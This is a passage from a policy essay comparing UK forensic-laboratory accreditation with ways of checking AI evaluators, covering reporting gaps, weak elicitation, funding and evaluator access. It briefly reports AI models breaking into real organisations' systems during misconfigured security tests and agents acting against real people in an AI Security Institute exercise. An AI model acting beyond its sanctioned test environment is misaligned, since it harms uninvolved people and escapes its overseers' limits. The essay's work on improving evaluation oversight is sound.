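Rennison announced in December 2011 that digital forensics would need accreditation, so the laboratories had time to make these changes before they were assessed. Yet when UKAS assessed one unit after 2015, the unit had not validated any of the methods for which it was seeking accreditation. This is some evidence against the objection that the laboratories might have made the changes without accreditation.

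### Similar faults in AI evaluation

Nobody seems to have inspected AI evaluators the way UKAS inspected these laboratories. But published results and evaluators' own accounts of their mistakes show several of the same faults. None of the sources on AI makes this comparison with forensics.

Failure to record settings is the easiest to document. UKAS found that one unit's written procedure didn't specify which tools or settings to use. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results from 635 AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It checked whether each result came with the basic details needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt and the limit on the length of the model's answer. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an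 outside organisation had both reported a result, the outside organisations had provided 16.6% of the details and the developers none.

Few of these benchmarks test for dangerous capabilities, but reports on dangerous-capability tests have the same weakness. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that developers' reports often left out basic details of method. They drew up a checklist of what to report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities, such as which version of the model the evaluator tested, whether its safeguards were on and how many times the evaluator ran the test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that developers still rarely publish enough for an independent researcher to rerun an evaluation. One of its examples is Mythos Preview, the model that AISI tested in April 2026. Anthropic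 published a long technical report and a risk assessment but redacted key sections of the assessment.

However, a detail missing from a public report may be in the evaluator's files. Evaluators can have good reasons to keep it there, since a full account of a biological test might help someone build a weapon. This strengthens the case for accreditation, because an assessor could read the files in confidence and tell readers whether the records exist. For individual reports, McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body such as AISI and publish a statement from it.

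Many evaluators of AI agents record only whether the agent passed or failed each task, which leaves a gap like that of forensic quality checks that can't detect missed data. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes faults that were found only when someone read the step-by-step logs. A scoring bug in one set of tasks had understated the ability of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and an overly strict marking rule in another had understated that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. In a test for a dangerous capability, faults like these could lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that a model lacks it.

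Faults can also inflate scores. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents, used an agent that came with a benchmark's official software. The agent's instructions included examples from the benchmark itself. The leaderboard's team discovered this only after evaluating the agent, and removed the results.

Software updates cause trouble in both fields. AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and METR all use a free library of ready-made tests called Inspect Evals. In autumn 2025 its maintainers asked users what was going wrong and received detailed replies from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. The problems included badly configured tools that failed silently and tests that began to work differently, unnoticed, after an update to other software. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, which reports these replies, is an appeal for funding, so the maintainers had a reason to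 stress the problems. But the complaints came from their most important users, who also said they had to do their own quality checks because they couldn't fully trust the library.

UKAS's approach to software updates could carry over to AI. Its assessors examine how a laboratory decides whether an update is risky and how it retests its methods. The schedule of accreditation doesn't specify which version of a program the laboratory uses, so a laboratory that does both well can install a new version without waiting for UKAS. Tully and colleagues suggested defining accreditation by technique instead of by device, because the list of devices was growing too quickly. For an AI evaluator, the technique could be building and running simulated networks.

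Evidence about untrained staff is harder to find, and there seems to be no survey of how AI evaluators train their staff or test their competence. Brundage and colleagues describe a shortage of qualified auditors, and the accreditation programme they propose includes tiered certificates for individuals, the lowest covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They also propose letting governments require that a whole organisation be accredited before they buy its services. The forensic findings suggest that accrediting organisations matters more than certifying individuals, because UKAS often found competent examiners in units that could not show that their methods worked.

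The most serious parallel is in the test environment. At one forensic unit, UKAS found workstations connected to the internet, which exposed case files to viruses and intruders. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into real organisations' systems during tests by Irregular, the security company. OpenAI said Irregular had meant to isolate its tests from the internet but had misconfigured them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames human oversight for another mistake, in which a fictional target company's name matched a real web domain.

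Irregular would not go into details when a journalist asked whether the flaw had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The company may have told its clients privately. A forensic unit would have had to tell the Regulator whether a serious fault affected one case or many.

An assessor who compared Irregular's set-up with its written plan would have had a fair chance of catching the open connection. The same check would probably not have prevented AISI's incident that summer, in which agents acted against real people. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and an assessor would have had to question the plan itself.

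## The case against: accreditation as box-ticking

An assessor can check fairly easily that a laboratory followed its plan, but judging whether the plan was any good is much harder. Most criticism of accreditation in digital forensics starts from this problem. Critics argue that the standard rewards what an assessor can see, mainly documents, and that working on documents takes time away from casework.

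### Copying a disk and explaining what is on it

Sommer, a practitioner and academic who had served on the Regulator's own digital forensics advisory group, made the most developed critique in *Accrediting digital forensics* (2018). Sommer argued that ISO/IEC 17025 works well for laboratories that run separate tests on things like blood, fibres and paint fragments. There, senior scientists research the science behind a test, then design and validate a procedure that technicians can carry out as routine work.

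Sommer saw a phone or a computer as more like a whole crime scene. Sometimes a court only needs to know whether a file is there, but often it also needs to know how the file got there, such as whether the owner created it or it arrived by email or file sharing. An expert may have to piece together web searches and messages and say what they suggest about someone's intentions. Sommer expected accreditation to be difficult for anything beyond acquiring and preserving data. He had doubts even about acquiring data from phones, because their security keeps improving.

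He also thought the standard was too slow. Some phone apps change every two weeks. It takes far longer to work out what traces an app leaves, publish the finding, build it into a reliable tool and validate the tool. In 2009 he had warned that strict rules would leave digital evidence at least a year behind the way criminals use computers.

Sommer wanted to keep ISO standards for copying data and combine them with other checks, including a government-backed scheme to certify individual experts, good-practice guides that judges could apply at their discretion, and scrutiny in court by an opposing expert. He admitted the result would be messy. His model for a cheaper scheme was Cyber Essentials, a British programme for organisations that can't afford to adopt the full international information security standards. Organisations certify themselves at its lower level.

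Tully and colleagues replied that the Regulator's 2017 codes already let a laboratory use a novel method before gaining accreditation for it, as long as the customer knew how far the laboratory had validated it. They also noted that some countries' accreditation bodies assess forensic laboratories against ISO/IEC 17020, which puts more emphasis on professional judgement. So outside assessment could still work even if Sommer was right about ISO/IEC 17025.

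He was probably right that interpretation fits the standard badly. The Regulator later had similar trouble with blood pattern analysis, in which an expert infers how bloodstains got there from their shape and position. According to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026), difficulties with applying either ISO standard significantly delayed the guidance, and a working group took on the job of considering other ways for practitioners to show compliance.

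But Sommer's alternative relies on checks that also have poor records. Sommer, a former lead assessor for the voluntary register of experts that closed in 2009, recalled that it paid assessors only £40 per assessment, while applicants complained about a £165 fee. Scrutiny in court needs an opposing expert, and Sommer conceded that there was no firm standard for identifying competent ones. Someone also has to pay these experts, and Tully (2018), in *Annual Report*, recorded that legal aid fees for forensic work had fallen to between 38% and 73% of their level before October 2011, without adjusting for inflation. Gary Pugh, Regulator from 2021 to 2025, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that lawyers had made relatively few challenges to the admissibility of evidence since the statutory Code took effect, which he attributed partly to court backlogs.

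### Tools that passed once

Practitioners were blunter. Rich2005, in *Is ISO17025 The Right Standard For Digital Forensics?*, called the standard dangerous because it gives an "illusion of accuracy and reliability". The makers of the main forensic tools constantly publish lists of bugs they have fixed, and some laboratory will have tested and passed the versions that contained those bugs. Unlike a chemical test, which may look for a single marker, a phone tool has to interpret a huge number of data structures, often using a programmer's best guess about an app whose source code is secret. It may therefore read one set of data correctly and misread the next.

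Respondents to a practitioners' survey, reported in Forensic Focus' *Challenges Of ISO 17025 Accreditation*, made the same complaint. One said that a laboratory could validate phone examination only by simplifying it until the test meant nothing, for instance by using a basic phone that makes calls and sends texts, when most people carry smartphones full of apps. In a doctoral thesis on digital forensic procedures and validation methods, Marshall (2022) argued that current validation may give a "false sense of assurance". He wanted evidence that tools had met their technical requirements, which he thought could be released without giving away trade secrets.

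Validation can't prove that a tool will always work, and the Code requires only that a laboratory know its method's limits. Rich2005 was very confident that this testing would find very few errors, and mostly obvious ones. That prediction looks doubtful, given the problems that some units found while preparing for UKAS accreditation.

Rich2005's point about software updates is stronger. An examiner who has to wait for checks on a new version may be stuck with an old one that has known bugs. Even a laboratory that doesn't have to wait for UKAS must do its own checks, which takes time.

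Rich2005 also described an imaginary murder case in which the examiner's tools work perfectly. The suspect's wife has died of poisoning, and his computer contains one ebook about murdering one's wife and another about poisons. A court convicts him. On appeal, a defence examiner finds that both books came in a download of 10,000, which the man had fetched for a book on car repair, and finds no sign that he opened either of them. The first examiner had reported the disk's contents accurately but had too little time to investigate how they got there. Rich2005 therefore argued for spending the money on defence examiners, and called their reviews at least ten times as important as accreditation. That figure is a guess, but validating the extraction tool would not prevent the error in the example.

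### The same work in every laboratory

Critics also objected to every laboratory validating the same tools separately. One survey respondent called it an "unconscionable waste of public man-hours" and asked why a single national body could not do it. Rich2005 wanted such a body to publish the faults it found, so that examiners could work around them until the manufacturer fixed them.

Most respondents did not know what accreditation had cost their organisation, but 15.1% put it at £50,000 or more. One described a department that spent well over £200,000, including salaries and lost time, on a failed application. It had cut two analysts' posts to pay for two quality managers, and most of the remaining analysts handled about 70% of their former caseload. In another department, two people worked full time on accreditation, leaving two to examine devices. These are anecdotes from a survey that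 practitioners ran themselves, and only 11.4% of respondents worked for organisations that already had accreditation. They do show that accreditation can take staff away from casework, a cost that UKAS's fees do not include.

The critics have largely won the argument about duplication. Pugh told peers that when he wrote his first annual report, 59 organisations were each validating methods and drawing up competency requirements independently. Forensic Focus' *Lessons Learned In Digital Forensics Standardization* describes how the government's defence laboratory had by then begun to develop shared sets of test data with known contents.

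Defenders of the regime have been less willing to accept blame for the paperwork. Tully wrote that the requirements were not bureaucratic in themselves, though a laboratory might choose a bureaucratic way of meeting them. Matt Gantley of UKAS gave peers much the same answer in 2025. Pugh had seen organisations "chase the badge", either so superficially that they failed or by building a management system that was far too complex. This defence is partly true, but laboratories had a reason to overdo the paperwork, because a cautious manager will write down more than the work needs when first assessments produce an average of 49 mandatory findings.

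### Resistance and acceptance

Wilson‐Kovacs and Wyatt (2023), in *The long journey of resistance toward acceptance*, drew on academic and practitioner accounts to explain the dispute in social science terms. They relate it to tensions within organisations and the profession, and to digital examiners' standing among other forensic scientists. On this view, examiners were arguing about their own role as well as whether a standard suited their work.

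Practitioners' remarks support this. One examiner complained that examiners used to follow one piece of evidence to the next but now had to stop where the written procedure stopped. The laboratory's manual allowed unusual techniques only after managers and several working groups had approved them. Another examiner, with nearly ten years in the field, wanted to leave it. Gareth Davies, one of Tully's co-authors, told Forensic Focus that an investigator may see a validated method as an attempt to take the skill out of the job. He blamed senior managers for handling the change badly.

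Some of the resistance faded as people gained experience of the system. Davies described police laboratories comparing test results and sharing their validation work with neighbouring forces. He also said that examiners had more opportunities to train because the standard requires it. One survey respondent was very sceptical at first but came to see accreditation as the only way forward. Tully reported one case in which standard methods and training had led to fewer requests for extra work from prosecutors and fewer challenges from the defence. The work may have improved, but defence challenges could also have fallen because fewer defendants could pay for an expert.

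When Marc Bailey became Regulator in 2025, he visited police forces and companies expecting complaints about bureaucracy, but was struck by their enthusiasm. People may be more tactful with a Regulator than in an anonymous survey. At the hearing where he said this, the chair quoted a recent commission's report that called the accreditation process "over-engineered" and disproportionate.

### Randox

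The most damaging evidence against accreditation comes from Randox Testing Services, a Manchester drug-testing laboratory that analysed samples for police forces across the country. In January 2017 the company told the Regulator that someone had manipulated its quality control data. Laboratories have to repeat the analysis of any batch of samples that fails its quality checks. Staff had apparently altered the data so that failed batches seemed to have passed, and unreliable results went to the police and the courts.

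Randox held accreditation to the appropriate standard, and later told the BBC that the alleged manipulation affected methods UKAS had accredited (*Police drop drug-testing probe over lack of funds*). The usual quality checks had missed it. Assessors learn a good deal by watching staff work, but people are unlikely to falsify data in front of them. UKAS responded by putting more emphasis on the "vertical audit", in which an assessor follows the records of a single case from beginning to end. Tully thought this more likely to expose manipulation than watching a range of laboratory activities.

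The problem came to light because a defendant fought a drug-driving charge. The defence hired its own expert, who could not agree with the prosecution's expert because of anomalies in the data, according to the High Court judgment in *The Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police v Christian Zuniga* (McFarlane, 2021). Randox investigated and found duplicated data that only someone with extensive knowledge of the system could have produced. In its *Response to Greater Manchester Police Decision*, Randox credits its own whistleblowing with exposing the matter, but it reported the problem after the defence expert had challenged the data.

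The police at first thought 484 samples might be affected, according to the NPCC's *Coordinated police operation underway to retest manipulated forensic tests*. The estimate rose to more than 10,500 cases. The inquiry then spread to Trimega, which had earlier operated on the same site and whose equipment Randox bought in 2014. By 2021 the police had identified 27,000 reports that appeared to be affected. More than 40 drivers had their convictions overturned, and the police dropped about 50 other drug-driving cases. Tully expected the retesting to take two to three years, because England and Wales had only 12 fully qualified toxicologists who could report on criminal cases. Some drugs also break down in storage, so a sample that had been over the legal limit might now test below it.

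No court has tried the allegations. Greater Manchester Police announced in November 2024 that they would take no further action against the seven suspects, because the force could not afford to go through all the material (Forensic Science Regulator, *Regulator's notification 07-2024*, 2024).

The alleged motive should worry supporters of accreditation even more than the failure to detect the manipulation. According to the judgment, the suspects allegedly manipulated data, including validation data, to gain accreditation quickly and win police work from competitors. If so, the demand for accreditation gave them a reason to cheat. Tully had found no sign of improper incentives or pressure from managers at Randox, but she wrote three years earlier, while the police were still investigating.

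The case partly supports Sommer's faith in opposing experts. A defence expert found what assessors had missed, but only after thousands of results had gone out. Earlier warnings had come from two family court cases, one of them from 2012, in which other laboratories' tests contradicted Trimega's findings that a woman had used drugs. One suspect later admitted to the police that he had helped cover up these discrepancies. The alleged manipulation continued until 2017.

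Tully concluded that no reasonable set of standards could be guaranteed to stop skilled and corrupt staff. She asked the other main toxicology laboratories to audit a random selection of their cases. They found no manipulation, though a small audit would probably have missed it if it was rare. She also wanted to make it easier for staff to speak up, because those who reported a colleague to the Regulator might have had no legal protection. The minutes of her advisory council, FSAC (2018), describe early work on an anonymous reporting tool, and the Regulator now has an anonymous reporting line.

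### Mistakes and bankruptcies

Accreditation ought to do better against incompetence and honest mistakes, since staff who are not hiding anything leave records that an assessor can learn from. It still misses some serious mistakes. Pugh told peers about another company that tested drivers' samples for drugs. The company appeared to comply with the Code and held full accreditation, yet his investigation ended with 1,700 prosecutions rescinded. He called it probably the largest quality failure he had dealt with. The company reported the problem itself, as the Code requires, so the duty to report worked even though accreditation had not prevented the failure.

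An assessor who visits to check whether examiners are competent has little reason to notice that their employer is about to run out of money. Sommer cited Key Forensic Services alongside Randox as evidence that accreditation does not guarantee quality, but Key Forensic Services failed financially, and the harm he described was that the police had to pay for a lot of retesting. A digital forensics supplier, Forensic Telecommunications Services, had stopped trading in April 2017. The police then had to retrieve data from it without being sure that there was still an unbroken record of who had handled the evidence.

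Accreditation can add to the financial strain when customers buy on price. Tully thought quality was at significant risk when price counted for more than half of a tender's score. She warned buyers against treating accreditation as a "tick-box qualifying criterion" and then choosing between accredited laboratories mainly on price.

### Consistent and wrong

A laboratory can also follow its procedure correctly every time and still mislead a court if the method can't support the conclusion. Examiners in the United States used to compare hairs under a microscope and give conclusive opinions about whose they were. But hairs from two people can look alike, so a resemblance can't establish identity. The FBI had to review every case in which examiners had given such opinions, and Tully and colleagues cite its 2015 findings as a particularly extreme example of what follows when courts accept a technique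 without enough scrutiny.

Two hair examiners with the same training could follow the same written steps, agree about every pair of hairs, and still be wrong. An assessor would see a well-run laboratory, and better records would not reveal the errors. To find them, someone would have to give the examiners many pairs of hairs from known people and count how often they matched hairs from different people.

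Supporters can fairly answer that this is what method validation means, and the Code requires it. But the laboratory itself usually defines what users need, sets the criteria for success and plans the test. If it sets out to show only that its examiners describe hairs consistently, it can pass its own test without checking the claim they make in court. An assessor has to notice that the laboratory has tested the wrong thing, which is difficult if the whole profession makes the same assumption.

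The Regulator has been trying to close this gap with guidance on how experts should interpret their findings. Eighteen working groups have been drafting versions for separate disciplines, and the concepts were new to some of them. In December 2025 Bailey told peers that he hoped to publish the general guidance the following month, more than 18 years after the government created the post of Regulator.

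### The Regulator's own criticism

Some of the critics' complaints now appear in the Regulator's official reports. In his last annual report, published in July 2026, a year after he left the post, Pugh acknowledged a "lack of alignment of accreditation with the aim of regulation". His main example was crime-scene work, where the first version of the Code required assessors to inspect all 149 sites from which police forces send out investigators, even though the sites within each forensic department followed the same procedures.

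Version 2 of the Code, in force since October 2025, requires accreditation for each department instead of each site. Forces also no longer have to test every batch of the swabs and other products they use to collect DNA, provided these are forensic grade. The Forensic Science Regulator estimates that this will save the police at least £350,000 a year, and that the changes to crime-scene rules will save about £1 million in total. That is about £23,000 for each of the 43 forces, not much more than the most common annual bill from UKAS.

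The change in who sets the requirements may matter more than the savings. Version 2 makes explicit that the Code takes precedence, and that the Regulator determines which ISO standard applies to an activity, how to interpret it and what the accreditation must cover. It dropped the accreditation requirement for crime-scene examination because the existing form of accreditation no longer showed whether a unit complied with the Code, and it set April 2027 for the requirement's return on new terms. The Regulator can also now apply only selected sections of the Code to an activity, although version 2 did not do this for any new activities.

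These changes deal with waste and poor fit, but do much less to address the complaints from digital forensics. The Regulator's digital specialist group does not expect accreditation requirements to change for laboratory work. Its members have discussed the need for more practical ways to check tools when frequent updates or manufacturers' secrecy make ordinary validation impractical. Sommer raised the problem of rapid change in 2009.

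### A box-ticking AI evaluator

None of these critics was writing about AI, but their warnings could apply to AI evaluators too. Suppose an accredited company tests a new model's hacking ability for a developer that hopes to release the model next month. The company records the model's exact version, the prompt, the tools, the token limit and the number of runs, and it keeps every log. Its staff have up-to-date training records. It validated its method last year by showing that its software graded an older model's attempts correctly and that repeated runs gave similar scores.

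But the elicitation is weak. The company still uses last year's prompt, a basic set of tools and last year's token limit. In all ten attempts, the new model fails to take over a simulated network. The company truthfully reports that it found no evidence that the model could do so. But if the token limit was too low for a network as hard as AISI's The Last Ones, the test was almost certain to give this result.

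A vertical audit would not reveal that the test is too easy to pass. An assessor could trace the published result back through the logs to the original settings and find that everything matched. Watching the staff would not reveal it either, because they would be following the procedure. The records accurately describe an inadequate test, as they do at the laboratory that validates its phone method using only calls and texts.

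AI evaluation may also have no equivalent of the defence expert. A driver facing conviction has a strong reason to question a drug test. When an evaluator reports that a model is safe, the developer has the result it wanted and the evaluator has been paid, so neither has much reason to question the finding. The people who would suffer if the result were wrong probably don't know the test took place, and they could not get the access needed to repeat it.

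The company might also win more business than a better evaluator. Strong elicitation takes skilled staff, time and computing power, and makes an unwelcome result more likely. If developers or governments require only accreditation and then choose on price, as some police forces did with laboratories, the evaluator that does the least elicitation can bid lowest. To prevent this, an assessor would have to ask what happened when the company gave the model better tools and a larger budget, and refuse accreditation if it had never tried.

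## The case for other checks on AI evaluators

Accreditation checks organisations. Several proposals for improving AI evaluation start instead with the individuals who do the work, or with the contracts that determine what evaluators can see and who pays them. None of these proposals rejects accreditation, but their supporters think other measures have to come first.

### Registering people first

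The UK government's September 2025 roadmap covers "AI assurance", a broad market that includes bias audits, reviews of company policy and tests of models. It compares three ways of raising quality. Professional certification or registration would apply to individuals. Process certification would give a quality mark to one procedure, such as a bias audit. Accreditation would apply to firms. The government chose professional certification or registration for the near term and judged the market "not yet mature enough" to get the full benefit of the other two.

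The government opposed process certification partly because it could be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and the cost kept many firms out. Assurance firms also combine procedures differently for each client, so it would be hard to say what a certificate covered. And because good practice is still changing, a certificate might give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist, and make it harder for a firm to switch to a better procedure. The government also opposed accreditation, arguing that firms offer too many different services for general requirements to cover them all, and that few suitable standards exist.

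The argument from variety is weak for dangerous-capability evaluators. UKAS accredits a forensic laboratory only for the activities listed on the laboratory's schedule, so nobody has to write requirements that fit both blood analysis and phone examination. An accreditation body could start with one activity, such as running simulated networks, and leave bias audits for later. The worry about false consensus is harder to dismiss. A standard that endorsed either the American or the British way of prompting in the 2024 exercise would have been arbitrary, but without a standard, an assessor has little basis for telling the weaker team to improve.

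The case for starting with people was that demand already existed. BCS, the professional body for IT, had called for a register, and firms would be able to show customers that their staff were on it. The government accepted that a register needs supporting training courses. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute had found that assurance firms mostly trained their own auditors, because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

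The government's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for people who work in cybersecurity. The failed register of forensic experts is a less encouraging precedent. Like that register, a register of AI auditors would not fix an employer's faulty methods, such as too low a token limit.

Registration has an advantage over accrediting the firm because it follows people from job to job. It could also help a junior tester whose manager wants a finding softened, since she could point to her profession's code of ethics. For that to work, the professional body must be able to remove people from the register, and clients must care who is on it.

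### The consortium

In June 2026, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, the preparatory group promised in the roadmap, for an initial period of one year. BCS leads it, and the other founding members include UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society. None of the eight founding members specialises in testing frontier models, the most capable models available.

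In its first year, the consortium is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills auditors need, and an account of the information they need from clients. BCS describes a professional register as the likely way for people to show they follow the code. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, professional certification will probably begin with AI auditing, the most mature part of the market. *One year on*, techUK's programme for a summit in late September 2026, described all three documents as still in progress. By then, the National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement, meant to give claims about AI systems a firmer basis in measurement.

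For dangerous-capability evaluators, the work on access to information could matter most. The government found that clients withhold information because they want to protect commercial secrets, don't appreciate the risks of their own systems, or can't tell what an auditor needs and fear handing over too much. Guidelines should help clients who are unsure what to share, but they will do little about a developer that knows what an evaluator needs and would prefer not to provide it.

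### Who UKAS accredits in AI

UKAS already accredits organisations that certify AI management, but not those that test AI. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, including who is responsible, how it handles risks and how it monitors performance. A certification body audits a company against that standard and issues a certificate. According to *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, published by UKAS, UKAS assesses the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers bodies that certify management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for those that certify AI management.

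UKAS announced that BSI was the first body to gain this accreditation, and ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS* (2025) reports that BSI had it by November 2025. Six other bodies were in the first group, 12 more were in line after them, and UKAS was observing auditors at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. The pilot has ended, and UKAS now handles applications routinely.

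Nobody in this process has to test a model. When an AI developer applies for a certificate, the auditor may ask whether the company has a procedure for testing models before release, who signs off the results and what happens when a model fails. The auditor does not run a hacking exercise or judge whether the company gave the model enough tokens. UKAS assesses the auditor's employer, but checks only that it audits competently. UKAS's accreditation of PECB, which certifies individuals as lead auditors against ISO/IEC 42001, does not require anyone to test a model either. UKAS would have to use a standard such as ISO/IEC 17025 to accredit an organisation for testing models.

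Even so, the roadmap suggested that certifying firms' management systems might be the most feasible way to improve AI assurance firms in the near term. UKAS's experience in forensics counts against this, since its assessors had little reason to trust a unit's results until the unit had validated its methods and tested its staff. Management certification would reach AI evaluators sooner than accreditation, but it would leave out these two checks, which matter most.

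### Rating the audit as well as the auditor

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can know how far to trust each audit, whoever carried it out. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole company.

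The first level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The second is a near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

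Accreditation does not show how much time and access an evaluator had. An excellent evaluator might spend a week with a public version of a model, and later spend three months inside the company that made it. It would hold the same accreditation both times, though its second report would deserve far more trust. A published level would let readers distinguish the two reports. The closest equivalent in forensics is the examiner's declaration of whether she followed the Code, but she rarely has to explain that she was given access to only part of a phone.

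The paper proposes giving auditors access to much more than the model. Depending on the scope of the audit, they should be able to examine the model's internal workings and how the company trained it, allocates computing power and makes decisions. They should also be able to interview staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its own premises, or have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditors' conclusions would carry conditions and lapse automatically if one no longer held, which would suit a field in which models change under the same name.

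Brundage and colleagues also set rules for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's choices. The company could correct factual errors but could not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues are less definite about fees. They say that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent exploration, but they do not make a ban on such payment one of their main recommendations.

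Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan. That is no reason to reject the plan, but it may help explain why the paper is stricter about what developers must hand over than about who should pay the auditors.

### Outside testing where developers find it useful

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are leading developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". Its report describes three uses. Outside assessors can confirm a developer's results by repeating tests or reviewing the reasoning. They can also test the model by different methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology. The Forum says this work complements a company's internal processes rather than replacing them.

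Unlike Brundage and colleagues, the Forum starts from the position that evaluators should get only the minimum information they need, and that companies should protect their training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and every outside organisation that holds them is another place they could be stolen from. The Forum also acknowledges the drawbacks of limited access. It notes that to repeat a test properly, an assessor may need a near-identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get, and that document reviews deal with how a safeguard is meant to work and may miss how it behaves in practice.

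The weak point is that the developer decides when outside testing is appropriate. According to the Forum, a light check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while one near a threshold might justify independent testing. But the developer usually relies on its own evaluations to judge how close a model is to a threshold. If poor elicitation has made a dangerous model look harmless, the developer will conclude that the model needs little outside checking, even though such models need it most.

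The Forum lists accreditation and sustainable funding for assessors among the things still to be developed. Its members could do a good deal to develop both.

### Who should pay

A developer that pays its evaluator could take its business elsewhere after an unwelcome result. METR avoids charging fees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November 2026, though the company supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and tokens. Tokens are not income, but a developer could still withdraw them from an evaluator that depends on them for its research.

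Refusing fees also limits how much an evaluator can do. METR's staff on that assessment amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. By contrast, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic also conceded that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

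A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. If much of Anthropic's billion goes to Accenture, that arrangement will be hard to reconcile with this principle. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has its own reasons to hope the models turn out to be safe.

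Pooled funding is one way to keep payment from influencing an evaluator's findings. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the evaluators, so a developer could not drop one for being strict. The fund would need rules on how much each company pays, and the independent body would need to tell strong evaluators from weak ones, which is the problem accreditation is meant to solve. The PCAOB, the American overseer on which Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors", is funded by pooled levies on listed companies and brokers, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor.

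Another proposal keeps the market but licenses the evaluators. In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested "regulatory markets" for AI. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license private bodies to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these bodies. Competition would reward bodies that kept up with the technology, but it could equally reward lenient ones unless the government could detect leniency and withdraw licences. Tully's warning about choosing between accredited laboratories on price would apply here too.

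Even with secure funding and a licence, an evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, unless the law removes that requirement. Draft EU rules described by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would do so for the European Commission.

### How much competence is worth without access

Advocates of auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, agree that a competent evaluator achieves little if it can't see enough or can't speak freely. Poor access most weakens reassuring results, which are also the ones developers most want to publish. If the public version of a model succeeds at a dangerous task, that proves the capability, but if it fails, an evaluator with poor access can't rule out that safeguards made the model refuse or that the company has a stronger version in-house.

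Access to a model doesn't make an evaluator competent either. The three government institutes' scores differed in 2024 even though each team could run the open model itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's new arrangements that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

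Forensic laboratories depend on their customers too. The police choose the laboratory, pay it and hold the evidence, and many forces now do the work in-house, so the examiner works for the organisation accusing the suspect. On paper, forensic examiners are less independent than METR. But a police force has few ways to hide an unfavourable result. An expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to whoever is paying, and prosecutors must disclose material that might undermine their case. The defence can also ask another expert to look at the data, if it can afford one.

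A suspect whose phone is examined has the strongest interest in what the examiner finds, but he doesn't hire her or decide which folders she may open. In AI evaluation, the company with the most to lose from a bad result owns the model, chooses the evaluator, decides what the evaluator sees and often has a say in what the public reads. Competing developers might like to challenge a rival's safety claims, but they have no right to examine its model.

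### METR inside Anthropic

The fullest recent example of deep access is METR's work at Anthropic. In its November assessment, METR tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the increase came from using AI in the research itself. This was not strictly a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it bears on safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems, and Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for such a speedup.

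METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

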